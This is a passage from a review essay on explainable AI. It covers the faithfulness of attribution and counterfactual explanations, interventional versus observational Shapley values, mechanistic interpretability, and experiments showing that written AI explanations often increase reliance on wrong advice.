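Either rule can be relaxed so that it only has to hold with some minimum probability. Sullivan thinks the relaxed version may suit engineers looking for bugs better than users, who want the actual reason for a decision rather than the most probable one.

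The leading attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, fail the mapping rule. Sullivan cites a comparison in which the best explanation method agreed with the model in just under 85% of cases, and LIME often did worse. But mapping is a poor test on its own, because a surrogate can match every output and still work differently from the model.

Elimination is more useful because it concerns the reasons for a single decision. The claim that a pneumonia patient's score is low because temperature and breathing are normal fails the elimination test. It implies that asthma is irrelevant, but the score would not be low without the asthma term.

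Sullivan knows of no experiment that applies the elimination rule, although the sufficiency test for attributions, which keeps only the top-scoring features, comes close. The evidence that LIME and SHAP break the rule is therefore indirect. Researchers have built models for which both methods hid the most important feature in their explanations, and others have found that slight changes to an input could alter an explanation considerably. Sullivan concludes that these methods probably distort more than they should. It remains unclear how often this happens in ordinary use, when no one is deliberately trying to make the explanations misleading.

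Passing the elimination test may still not be enough for a user. Suppose a model refuses a loan because the applicant has low income and high debt, and either would have been enough for a refusal. An explanation that mentions only income passes the test, because the model would refuse the loan even without the debt. But if the applicant then finds a better-paid job, the model will refuse again because of the debt. This supports another of Sullivan's requirements, that designers decide what an explanation is for before choosing the rule to match.

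Sullivan's criticism of counterfactual explanations depends mainly on that requirement. Defenders of these explanations say they cannot be false, because they come from querying the model itself. Sullivan answers that a method must still choose among many true counterfactuals. If gender made the largest difference to a loan refusal, a method meant to give practical advice would leave it out, because the applicant cannot act on it, and might report that paying off some debt would have secured the loan. This would be true, and perhaps useful, but it would conceal discrimination. Sullivan accepts such a report if the lender labels it as advice, but not as an account of why the model refused the loan.

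Practical advice has a standard of its own, which many counterfactual methods also miss. It has to be right about how one change in a person's life affects others. Moving to a better-paid job raises an applicant's income, for instance, but resets the time spent with the current employer, which the model may also count. Sullivan cites a survey by Karimi and colleagues, which found that most work on generating such advice does not even try to represent these connections. (The next section considers what has to link a model to the world before its explanations can tell us about the world.)

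The bat model would fail a strict version of the test, because it distorts things that do affect evolution. Sullivan allows other kinds of idealisation but insists that their defenders justify each one for its purpose. One candidate is to use several imperfect explanations together, as chemists do with two incompatible models of chemical bonds. An attack designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so using both would give some protection. Someone would still need a way to combine conflicting explanations.

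The gas law has one more advantage over LIME, which is its audience. People who use it generally know that real molecules interact. A loan applicant who sees a bar chart of reasons usually does not know that it approximates the model, let alone where the approximation fails. Sullivan therefore wants designers to check that users recognise the limits of an explanation. (A later section describes experiments on how misleading explanations affect people's decisions.)

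### The case for mechanism

Because of the weaknesses of surrogates, other philosophers ask researchers to study the model itself. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, borrows a method from biology and neuroscience. Researchers describe what a system does, break it into parts, identify what each part does, and rebuild the mechanism where possible to check their account.

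Rabiza's clearest example is an OpenAI study of the image classifier InceptionV1. Some neurons in its fifth layer respond to curves. The researchers traced the connections leading to these neurons and found that earlier layers detect simple lines, which later layers assemble into curves. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand to work the same way, and the resulting curve detectors responded much like the trained ones. The rationalisation objection in its usual form does not apply to this account, because the account describes the network's own parts and the researchers tested it by building them. However, it covers only a small part of a 22-layer network, and Rabiza doubts that anyone can give a complete account of a large model in practice.

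In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that safety requires knowledge of a model's mechanism as well as testing, because no one can test every possible input. One of their examples is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it, a mistake that ordinary testing had not led anyone to expect. An attribution method could have highlighted the label, but would not have explained why CLIP relied on it instead of the fruit. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and to predict in other images. Kästner and Crook ask what could happen if an airport used a system with a similar weakness to scan for weapons.

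A mechanistic explanation depends on a description of the behaviour it explains, so treating the two as alternatives would be misleading. Rabiza notes that philosophers identify a mechanism by the phenomenon it produces. The researchers could not have looked for the neurons behind CLIP's mistake without first describing the mistake, and with a vague or incorrect description they would have looked for the wrong parts. Behaviour descriptions also remain useful to people who never see the mechanism. Which of the two to show a given user is still a practical question.

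### What each side grants about users and engineers

Defenders and critics of simplified explanations disagree less about repairing models than their general claims suggest. The defenders do not recommend these explanations for repairs. Zerilli limits the argument to judging whether a decision was justified, and says that preventing malfunctions and improving performance call for design-level explanations. Páez thinks simple surrogate models are most useful to the people a decision affects. Developers can use them to look for faults, but Páez calls them clearly inadequate for changing the algorithm or its implementation.

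Defenders of mechanistic explanations, in turn, concede that simpler explanations can be useful. Rabiza accepts that understanding a mechanistic explanation usually takes technical skill, and that simplified, higher-level descriptions may serve end users better. Rabiza hopes to produce these by describing the mechanism in more or less detail for different people, but calls for studies of whether they would understand the result. Kästner and Crook grant that LIME has helped people choose between classifiers, and that counterfactual explanations are crucial for people who want to change a decision about themselves. They object to relying on such methods to understand the whole system.

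Zerilli and Páez still disagree about whether a user's simple explanation needs a deeper one behind it. Zerilli thinks a short explanation that predicts well can be acceptable even if no complete account exists. Páez replies that when a model unexpectedly harms someone, its record of accuracy cannot settle who is responsible, and someone has to find out why it went wrong. In the airport example, a security officer only needs to know that a written label can fool the scanner, but an engineer who wants to remove the weakness needs an explanation in terms of neurons.

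## When does explaining a model also explain the world?

Some people study a model mainly to learn about its subject. A biologist who trains a model to predict how cancer cells respond to a drug cares about the genes, and any other model that pointed to the right ones would do just as well. Boge says in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems* that in science generally, explaining the model is the immediate aim and understanding the phenomenon is the ultimate one. The biologist risks mistaking a true statement about the model for one about cells. The two can differ simply because of how attributions are calculated, as in SHAP, the method behind the list of factors in the child-welfare tool Sibyl.

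### How Shapley values divide the credit

SHAP scores are Shapley values, which come from a 1953 paper on dividing fairly what a group of players earns together. Players join the group one at a time, and each gets credit for the amount by which the total changes on joining. That amount can depend on who joined earlier, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

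M is the number of players, and the sum runs over all M! orders in which they could join. S is the set of players who joined before player i, and v(S) is what that set earns.

When the method explains a model, the players are the inputs and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. A model cannot run with inputs missing, so someone has to decide how to fill in the unknown ones. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two ways of doing so:

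- The *interventional* version draws the unknown inputs from the whole population, which breaks any link between them and the known ones.
- The *observational* version, also called conditional, draws them only from cases that match the known inputs, which keeps the links. Here v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Suppose a lender's model uses age and years of work, and we know only that the applicant is 19. The interventional version might fill in 30 years of work, taken from an older applicant. The observational version would use only values found among 19-year-olds.

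### An input the model ignores

The model f = x₁, which returns its first input and ignores x₂, shows how much this choice matters. Both inputs follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and have a correlation of 0.8. The case to explain is x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the output is 1.

The calculation starts with the expected output for each set of known inputs.

| Known inputs | Interventional v | Observational v |
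|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only when x₂ alone is known. The interventional version then draws x₁ from the whole population, where its average is 0, while the observational version averages x₁ only over cases in which x₂ = 1. For standard normal variables, the average of x₁ in those cases is the correlation times x₂, or 0.8.

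With two inputs there are two possible orders, and each input's score is its average contribution.

| Order | Interventional: x₁ | Interventional: x₂ | Observational: x₁ | Observational: x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 |
| **Score** | **1** | **0** | **0.6** | **0.4** |

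Both pairs of scores add up to 1, the difference between this output and the average output. But the observational version gives a score of 0.4 to an input that could take any value without changing the output. With a correlation of ρ, the observational scores would be 1 − ρ/2 and ρ/2, so two almost perfectly correlated inputs would get almost equal scores.

Both calculations are correct. The interventional scores describe what the model does with each input, and the observational scores describe how much we can learn about the output from each input. Someone who learns that x₂ = 1 learns something about x₁, and therefore about the model's output.

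Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health records from 25,535 Americans. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but left out body mass index. Body mass index had an interventional score of zero but a nonzero observational score, because it is correlated with inputs the model did use. They suggest that observational scores could help detect bias, since a model can depend on a sensitive characteristic through other inputs even after its designers have removed it. They acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis would reveal that too. If a prisoner wants to know what a parole tool considered, and race was not an input, a nonzero observational score for race would be a clue that criminal history stands in for race, but it would wrongly suggest that the tool used race directly.

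### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments to find out which version suits which purpose. In one, they trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans to predict who would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then changed up to ten of them, one after another, to the population average and recorded how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking.

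The interventional ranking was almost certain to do better because of how its scores are calculated. As in Sibyl's linear model, the interventional score is the feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the log-odds change when that feature moves to the average. The experiment confirms that interventional scores correctly describe what this model would do. It doesn't show whether a real applicant could change one feature without affecting others, or would be more likely to repay after changing it.

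In the other experiment, the goal was to learn about genes. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and simulated a drug response so that they would know which genes caused it. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random as the causes and defined the response as the sum of those genes' activity plus random noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a regression that sets many weights to zero, and produced two rankings of the genes by the average size of their scores. Both rankings beat chance, and the observational one recovered more of the 40 true genes at every position in the list.

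The reason is that a Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, and a dropped gene may be the real cause. In the small example, suppose the response depends on x₂ but the Lasso kept x₁. The interventional score of x₂ is then 0, and a biologist would cross it off the list of genes to test in the laboratory. Its observational score of 0.4 would keep it on the list, though still below x₁, and a gene with no effect would also score 0.4 if it had the same correlation. When Chen and colleagues switched to Elastic Net, a regression that shares weight among correlated genes, the model itself spread the credit, so choosing a different model can provide part of the benefit of observational scores.

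Chen and colleagues conclude from these results that a person who wants to know about a particular model, such as a refused applicant, needs interventional scores, which are *true to the model*. A person who wants to know about a process in nature, and doesn't care which of many equally good models training happened to produce, needs observational scores, which are *true to the data*. Chen and colleagues think most uses of explainable AI are like the applicant's.

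### Why the dispute continues

Researchers have argued over the two versions since before 2020. Defenders of the interventional version insist that an input which never changes the output must score zero. Critics answer that this version runs the model on impossible cases. In the example, x₂ falls below −1 in about one in 740 real cases with x₁ = 1, but the interventional version inserts such a value about one time in six. This is harmless when the model's output doesn't depend on x₂. But a complex model's training data would include almost no such cases, so its outputs for them could be nearly anything.

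Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent. They think that asking which method is correct is usually a badly posed question, because every attribution rests on assumptions, and they want studies to state their assumptions. This supports the part of Chen and colleagues' rule that concerns the model.

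A more serious objection to the other half of the rule is that an explanation can be "true to the data" without being true to the process that produced the data. *FADO* (2026) argues that neither version identifies that process, since both only attribute a fitted model's predictions to its inputs. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) makes the same criticism and instead computes a causal version, in which v(S) is the expected outcome if someone intervened to set the inputs in S to their values and let the effects spread.

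The causal version needs someone to supply a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. In the small example, suppose now that the outcome in the world is x₁ itself. If x₂ causes x₁, then setting x₂ to 1 raises x₁ to 0.8 on average, and the scores are 0.6 and 0.4. If x₁ causes x₂, or something else causes both, then setting x₂ has no effect on x₁, and the scores are 1 and 0. All three situations produce identical data, with a correlation of 0.8, so no calculation from the data alone can distinguish them. In the cancer study, the causal graph is roughly what the biologist was hoping to discover.

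So the observational version is best understood as a way to list candidates. It can also make people overconfident. In an audit with professional analysts, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) found that conditional Shapley values significantly raised the analysts' confidence without making them more accurate.

### A faithful account of a reliable model

Oh and Jin argue that better attribution methods might not close this gap. Even if a model predicted the world perfectly and an explanation described the model perfectly, the explanation might not describe the structure of the phenomenon, by which they mean its causal or mechanistic organisation. Checks of reliability and faithfulness don't test how the world produces its outcomes, so perfect results on both leave that open.

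In 2021 DeGrave and colleagues studied networks trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images, and heat maps faithfully showed which regions they used. These included lung tissue, but also the edges of the image and the markers that label left and right. When the researchers swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image, the output changed much more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, so the markers were correlated with the diagnosis. The networks lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals. The heat maps showed markers and lung tissue in the same way, so only someone who knew where the images came from and what radiologists look for could tell that using the markers was a mistake.

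Testing at new hospitals exposed the model's reliance on the markers because their link to the diagnosis broke there. Some links may never break, possibly including the one between the diagnosis and how a patient is positioned for an X-ray, part of which held in both of the study's datasets. If that link held in every population anyone could test, a model that relied on positioning and a model that relied on signs of disease would make identical predictions, and such testing could not tell them apart. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish them, but researchers would have to create or find that case, by editing an image or by locating a ward that positions everyone alike. To do either, they must already know something about the disease or about how hospitals take X-rays.

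Finally, Oh and Jin imagine a model that uses no misleading feature and is right about every possible input. There could still be two such models, one that works as the phenomenon does and one that reaches the same answers in a different way. A scientist with a faithful explanation of either would have the same evidence. If her model happened to have the right structure, her belief about the world would be true, but only by luck.

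Engineers could try to remove the luck by building known causal structure into the model. Oh and Jin reply that this structure would come from the engineers' assumptions, and that the model could still carry out each step in its own way.

The argument is sound, but it would apply equally to any theory accepted only because its predictions came true. Scientists use experiments and their knowledge of neighbouring subjects to choose between rival theories, and Oh and Jin accept that these same resources can turn a model's explanation into a serious hypothesis. They distinguish a *how-possibly* explanation, which describes one way the phenomenon might work, from a *how-actually* explanation, which describes how it does work. A reliable model and a faithful explanation of it are not enough to establish a how-actually explanation without evidence from outside the model. Even a how-possibly explanation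 deserves attention only if it fits existing theory or can be tested.

This gap also exists in practice. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) describes an experiment in which Vafa and colleagues trained models on the orbits of planets. The models predicted the paths accurately, but when the researchers probed them, they consistently found no sign of Newton's mechanics, so a faithful explanation of such a model would teach a student nothing about gravity.

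### What a model can show about the world

In *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) are more hopeful, and seem at first to contradict Oh and Jin. They agree that the parts of a neural network seldom represent anything in the world. For example, one unit in an image classifier responded to cat heads, car bodies and bees. But they argue that the network as a whole can represent something real, because training pushes it towards the best possible prediction, which can be defined using statistical theory. For a model trained to minimise squared error, the best prediction is the average outcome for cases with the given inputs.

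Their procedure has five steps, starting with a question about the world. In their example, a researcher has data on pupils in Portugal, with 32 attributes for each, and wants to know how language skill relates to mathematics skill.

1. State the question formally. Here it is the expected maths grade, Y, for a given grade in Portuguese, Xₚ.
2. Check that a perfect model could answer it. A perfect model m uses all the attributes, so the researcher has to average out the others: E[Y | Xₚ] = E[m(X) | Xₚ].
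3. Choose an explanation method that performs this averaging. One exists already, the conditional partial dependence plot.
4. Estimate the answer by averaging the trained network's predictions over pupils with the same Portuguese grade.
5. Calculate the uncertainty that comes from limited data and from an imperfect model.

In a straight-line model, each additional point in Portuguese was associated with 0.77 more points in maths, on a scale from 0 to 20. The network, which used all the attributes, reduced the squared error from 16.0 to 8.9. Its results suggested that the maths grade depends strongly on the Portuguese grade only for Portuguese grades between about 8 and 17. Few pupils had grades outside that range, and the margins of error there were wide. The margins are also valid only if the training method finds the right model on average, which nobody can test. Freiesleben and colleagues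 do not claim that a question this simple needs machine learning.

The averaging in step 4 preserves the links between attributes, as observational Shapley values do. If the researcher had combined each Portuguese grade with randomly drawn values of the other attributes, the plot would have described how the network treats unrealistic pupils. An auditor may want to know that. Freiesleben and colleagues complain that explanation research often confuses the auditor's aim with the scientist's.

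The procedure yields an association, so it cannot show whether lessons in Portuguese would improve anyone's maths. Freiesleben and colleagues state that no causal conclusion follows without further assumptions. This limit removes most of the conflict with Oh and Jin, who do not count predictive regularities as structure. Applied to the pneumonia records, the procedure would correctly show that patients with asthma died less often, but doctors would still have to find out why.

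Even an association holds only for the population the data came from. In the X-ray images, the markers did go with the diagnosis, but only because of how someone had assembled the collection. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want scientists to audit a model repeatedly before learning from it. Auditing is easiest when people already know the right answer, as they did with asthma. A real discovery would also look wrong or unfamiliar at first, and nothing in the model distinguishes it from a fault.

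### Evidence that links the model to its subject

According to Freiesleben and colleagues, Sullivan's earlier work argues that people can learn about the world from a complex model if they can assess the "link uncertainty", meaning how well evidence connects the model to the phenomenon. Oh and Jin report that Sullivan also denies that a model must resemble its subject to be useful. It can offer a how-possibly explanation if people can use something outside it, such as a well-confirmed theory, to translate facts about the model into claims about the world.

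In the X-ray case, decades of radiology link cloudy patches in the lung to infection, but nothing links infection to the letter in the corner of the image. Examining the network's internals in more detail would not change this.

Oh and Jin take Sullivan's position as support for theirs, since the evidence linking the model to the world comes from outside the model. They differ mostly in emphasis. Sullivan stresses that people can gain understanding with an opaque model once that link is good, while Oh and Jin stress that the explanation did not supply it. Either way, an explanation can save a scientist a great deal of searching by suggesting where to look, but checking the suggestion still takes about as much work.

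*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) applies this to research on model internals. It treats a mechanism found in a model as a source of hypotheses about the subject, which scientists should test independently of the analysis and, where possible, of the model.

Results so far are mixed. Many of these studies use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Posner and colleagues report that in protein models, these features match things biologists already knew about, such as the sites where other molecules bind. Models of gene activity in single cells have done worse. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) tested whether these models' attention weights, which show how strongly the model connects one gene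 with another, reveal which genes control which. The weights mostly reflected which genes are active together.

Outside tests can also weaken a finding without refuting it. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, reported an internal feature that responds to prophages, which are viruses that have inserted themselves into bacterial DNA. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested the feature on its own set of genomes. The feature responded cleanly in some genomes and gave mostly noise in others. It scored 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.680 for an ordinary classifier built on the same model.

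### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Chess offers a cleaner test, because experts can try out what they have learned. AlphaZero became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside it for ideas that people did not have, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles.

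They represented a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations. When AlphaZero considers a position, it compares many possible continuations. The team searched for a vector v that scores the chosen continuation at least as high as a rejected one at every move t, while using as few activations as possible:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻

Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations along the chosen and rejected continuations, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries.

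Most of the vectors found this way were useless for teaching, so the team filtered them. To catch ideas learned late in training, it used positions where AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version of it chose different moves. It then tested whether each concept could be taught to a much earlier version, which had chosen the same move as the finished version less than 20% of the time on that concept's positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. To check for novelty, the team kept only vectors that were easier to reconstruct from activations produced by AlphaZero's games than from those produced by grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

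Each grandmaster received four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers had used the model's mechanism to choose what to teach, but they showed the grandmasters only chess positions and moves, without any activations or names for the concepts.

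| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. If each concept counts as one observation, eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain would still be unlikely to be pure chance, but the evidence for it is much weaker than it would be with the published standard error.

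The study also had no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson in between. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept and concede that the second set may have been easier, or that the lesson may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess website Lichess, raises another doubt, about a puzzle that illustrates one of the concepts. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to its natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked a pawn into advancing, and then retreated to that same square. The pawn's advance lets White later come out ahead with a queen sacrifice that would otherwise lose. Players already know that provoking a weakness can be useful. The post suggests that grandmasters miss such moves because they cannot calculate as far as AlphaZero, not because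 they lack the concept.

The study's scoring cannot show whether AlphaZero's moves are good, because it defined the correct answer as the move AlphaZero would have played. The outside evidence that these moves are good is AlphaZero's considerable strength in actual games, and anyone can check a given line by playing through it. The study does not report whether the grandmasters won more games afterwards or would have agreed with another strong program. The claim that AlphaZero's moves contain good ideas therefore has much better support than the claim that the four grandmasters learned thirteen new concepts.

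### A sign of Alzheimer's disease in blood

A medical explanation can't be checked the way a move in a game can, by playing the line through to see who wins. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, examined Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model built by Prima Mente. Pleiades reads fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. Prima Mente had trained a classifier on top of it to detect Alzheimer's disease, using samples from 81 people, about half of whom had the diagnosis. The two groups were well matched for age and sex.

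To find out what the classifier relied on, Goodfire first checked which biological facts it could read from the activations in the model's last layer. It could clearly read the length of each fragment and its methylation, a chemical marking that affects which genes are active. The classifier doesn't necessarily use every fact present in its activations, so Goodfire then split them with a sparse autoencoder and traced which features drove the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. This was surprising because earlier research had connected Alzheimer's with methylation, not fragment length.

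Goodfire then tested the idea without the large model. It computed seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were useful in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the training data. It used these 11 in a logistic regression, which it tested on 25 people from a separate study. In the table, an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

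| Information used | AUC in the separate study | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

This is the second of three paths Boge describes from a model to an understanding of its subject, in which scientists use what a model has learned to build a simpler one that people can read. The separate study makes the result more convincing because its participants differed in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. The idea is also biologically reasonable, since researchers already use fragment length in work on early cancer detection. The regression did no better than chance on people with Parkinson's disease (AUC 0.51), which suggests that it was not just detecting general brain damage.

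But the data cover only 25 people, and the intervals for length and methylation overlap widely, so the results do not firmly show that length is the better sign. Goodfire also acknowledges a deeper problem. Its analysis shows what drives the model's predictions, but it says fragment length might reflect either the disease or how someone collected the samples. In the second case, fragment length would be like the markers on the X-rays.

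Goodfire says it is testing larger groups. These tests will narrow the intervals, but they can reveal a fault in sample collection only if the new samples don't share it. Goodfire had no laboratory evidence of how Alzheimer's changes the length of DNA fragments, though such evidence would answer the question more directly.

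## Do domain-level explanations improve people's decisions?

A biologist can test a model's idea in the laboratory, but a doctor, loan officer or birdwatcher usually has to decide about one case quickly, with the model's advice on the screen. In experiments on people in that position, explanations on average made decisions little more accurate than AI advice alone did, and written reasons often made people more likely to follow the advice whether or not it was right. The main exceptions were tasks in which an explanation let people check the answer themselves.

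### What people say and what they do

People like explanations in words. The shoppers in the MIND-X study preferred prose to highlighted words on every measure. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a language model turned SHAP scores into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the scores alone in 93% of cases, and usually understood the model's reasoning much better. But the stories didn't affect whether people agreed with the model's decisions.

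Satisfaction and trust matter because people may ignore a system they dislike. But Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) point out that designers should aim for the right amount of trust. People overlook a system's errors when they trust it too much and reject good advice when they trust it too little. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

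For a decision with two options, such as whether a student will pass or fail, a short formula connects reliance with accuracy:

accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)(1 − w)

Here a is the share of cases in which the AI is right, r is how often people follow it when it is right, and w is how often they follow it when it is wrong. With only two options, anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer.

Suppose the AI is right in 70% of cases, and people follow 85% of its right advice (r) and 60% of its wrong advice (w). Their accuracy is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 71.5%. If an explanation raises both rates by five percentage points, accuracy rises to 73.5%, although people have become no better at telling good advice from bad. If it raises r by three points and w by seven, accuracy stays at 71.5%, which doesn't show that people now follow more wrong advice. An experiment therefore has to report r and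 w separately to show whether an explanation improved people's judgement.

### The average effect is small

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people classified cases. It reports the results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, corrected for small samples.

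| Comparison | Effect on accuracy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice with an explanation, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with an explanation, against AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, in studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

The large effect in the top row comes mostly from the advice. Adding an explanation to that advice has an effect of 0.09 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of people's accuracy were ten percentage points, for example, that would be a gain of about 0.9 points. In the most careful studies, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

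Haag also compared types of explanation and found effects of 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. These differences could easily be due to chance. All three types give information about the model's inputs and outputs. The meta-analysis did not cover free-standing reasons written in the language of the subject, so we can't tell from its small average effect whether those work better.

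In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) use the harder test of whether a person with AI advice does better than either the person or the AI alone. An earlier meta-analysis of 74 studies had found that, on average, the combination does worse than the better of the two. Berger and colleagues recorded whether participants in those same studies were told the correct answer after each case.

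When people had explanations but no such feedback, the combination did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). When people had both explanations and feedback, the combination did better, but the interval included zero (g = 0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48). In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. People plausibly learn from feedback which explanations tend to accompany mistakes.

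The evidence for that reading is weak. Only 24 of the 172 results with explanations came from conditions with feedback. As Berger and colleagues acknowledge, none of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Written reasons and wrong advice

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), participants judged whether reviews were positive and answered logic questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not increase this benefit. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

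Language models now write much more fluent explanations, and several recent experiments have tested these explanations. Marusich and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 320 people. Half used facts such as study time and earlier failures to judge whether a student would pass a class, and half judged whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation based on the student's or worker's circumstances, written to be neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

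The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.44), but they did affect how often people followed the AI. People followed it most often after the neutral explanation. The researchers had expected reliance to increase with persuasiveness, but it seemed to level off with the most extreme version, perhaps because people found the exaggeration unconvincing. Designers therefore can't prevent overreliance just by asking a language model for a neutral tone.

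A further, unplanned analysis suggests why accuracy didn't improve. Much of the extra reliance came from cases where the AI was wrong. In the formula, w rose at least as much as r. About 30% of people who saw only the prediction were more accurate than the AI, compared with 31% of those who saw neutral explanations and 23% of those who saw persuasive ones, but these differences were not statistically significant.

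This experiment also bears on Berger and colleagues' hopes for feedback, because every participant learned the correct answer after every decision. Twenty decisions may have been too few to learn from. There may also have been little to learn, since a language model can write equally sensible paragraphs for right and wrong predictions.

The same pattern is stronger among medical students. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave 257 students at a Chinese teaching hospital 15 real clinical cases each. The students estimated how likely each diagnosis was, saw advice from GPT-4, and then revised their estimates. The advice was right in 73.4% of cases. Some students also saw a domain-level explanation of the form "diagnosis A because of symptoms X, Y and Z".

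With explanations, the students' diagnostic accuracy was 4.3 percentage points higher when the AI was right and 4.6 points lower when it was wrong. Khanna and colleagues give the net effect as a gain of 3.2 points, but their own figures imply less:

0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6 ≈ 1.9

The published figure is the gain before subtracting the loss. By the same arithmetic, if all mistakes are equally serious, explanations would do more harm than good when the AI is right in less than about 52% of cases. A system that is right in 75% of cases overall may well fall below that level on rare diseases.

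The students could still partly tell good advice from bad. They revised their estimates as if the explained advice were 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong, so they gave wrong advice somewhat less weight, but still too much. Explanations had the largest effect on students who were most uncertain beforehand, raising their accuracy by 13.8 points when the advice was right and lowering it by 14.4 points when it was wrong.

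Khanna and colleagues suggest showing an explanation only when the AI's confidence is above a threshold. That would help if the AI's confidence reliably indicated its accuracy, but an AI that relies on a shortcut can be confident and wrong.

Experienced professionals also have this problem. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025) reports on 3,002 decisions by 228 evaluators about which of 48 innovations deserved further attention. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) says that the recommendations alone improved decisions, but that adding rationales made evaluators more compliant, and the improvement disappeared. The evaluators became especially likely to follow advice to reject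 a proposal, so they rejected more ideas that an independent expert panel thought should advance.

The panel's opinion is a judgement, and nobody yet knows which innovations will succeed. Still, the researchers' account of why this happens fits the other experiments. People who read a persuasive rationale put less effort into checking the proposal, and they miss some chances to rightly overrule the AI.

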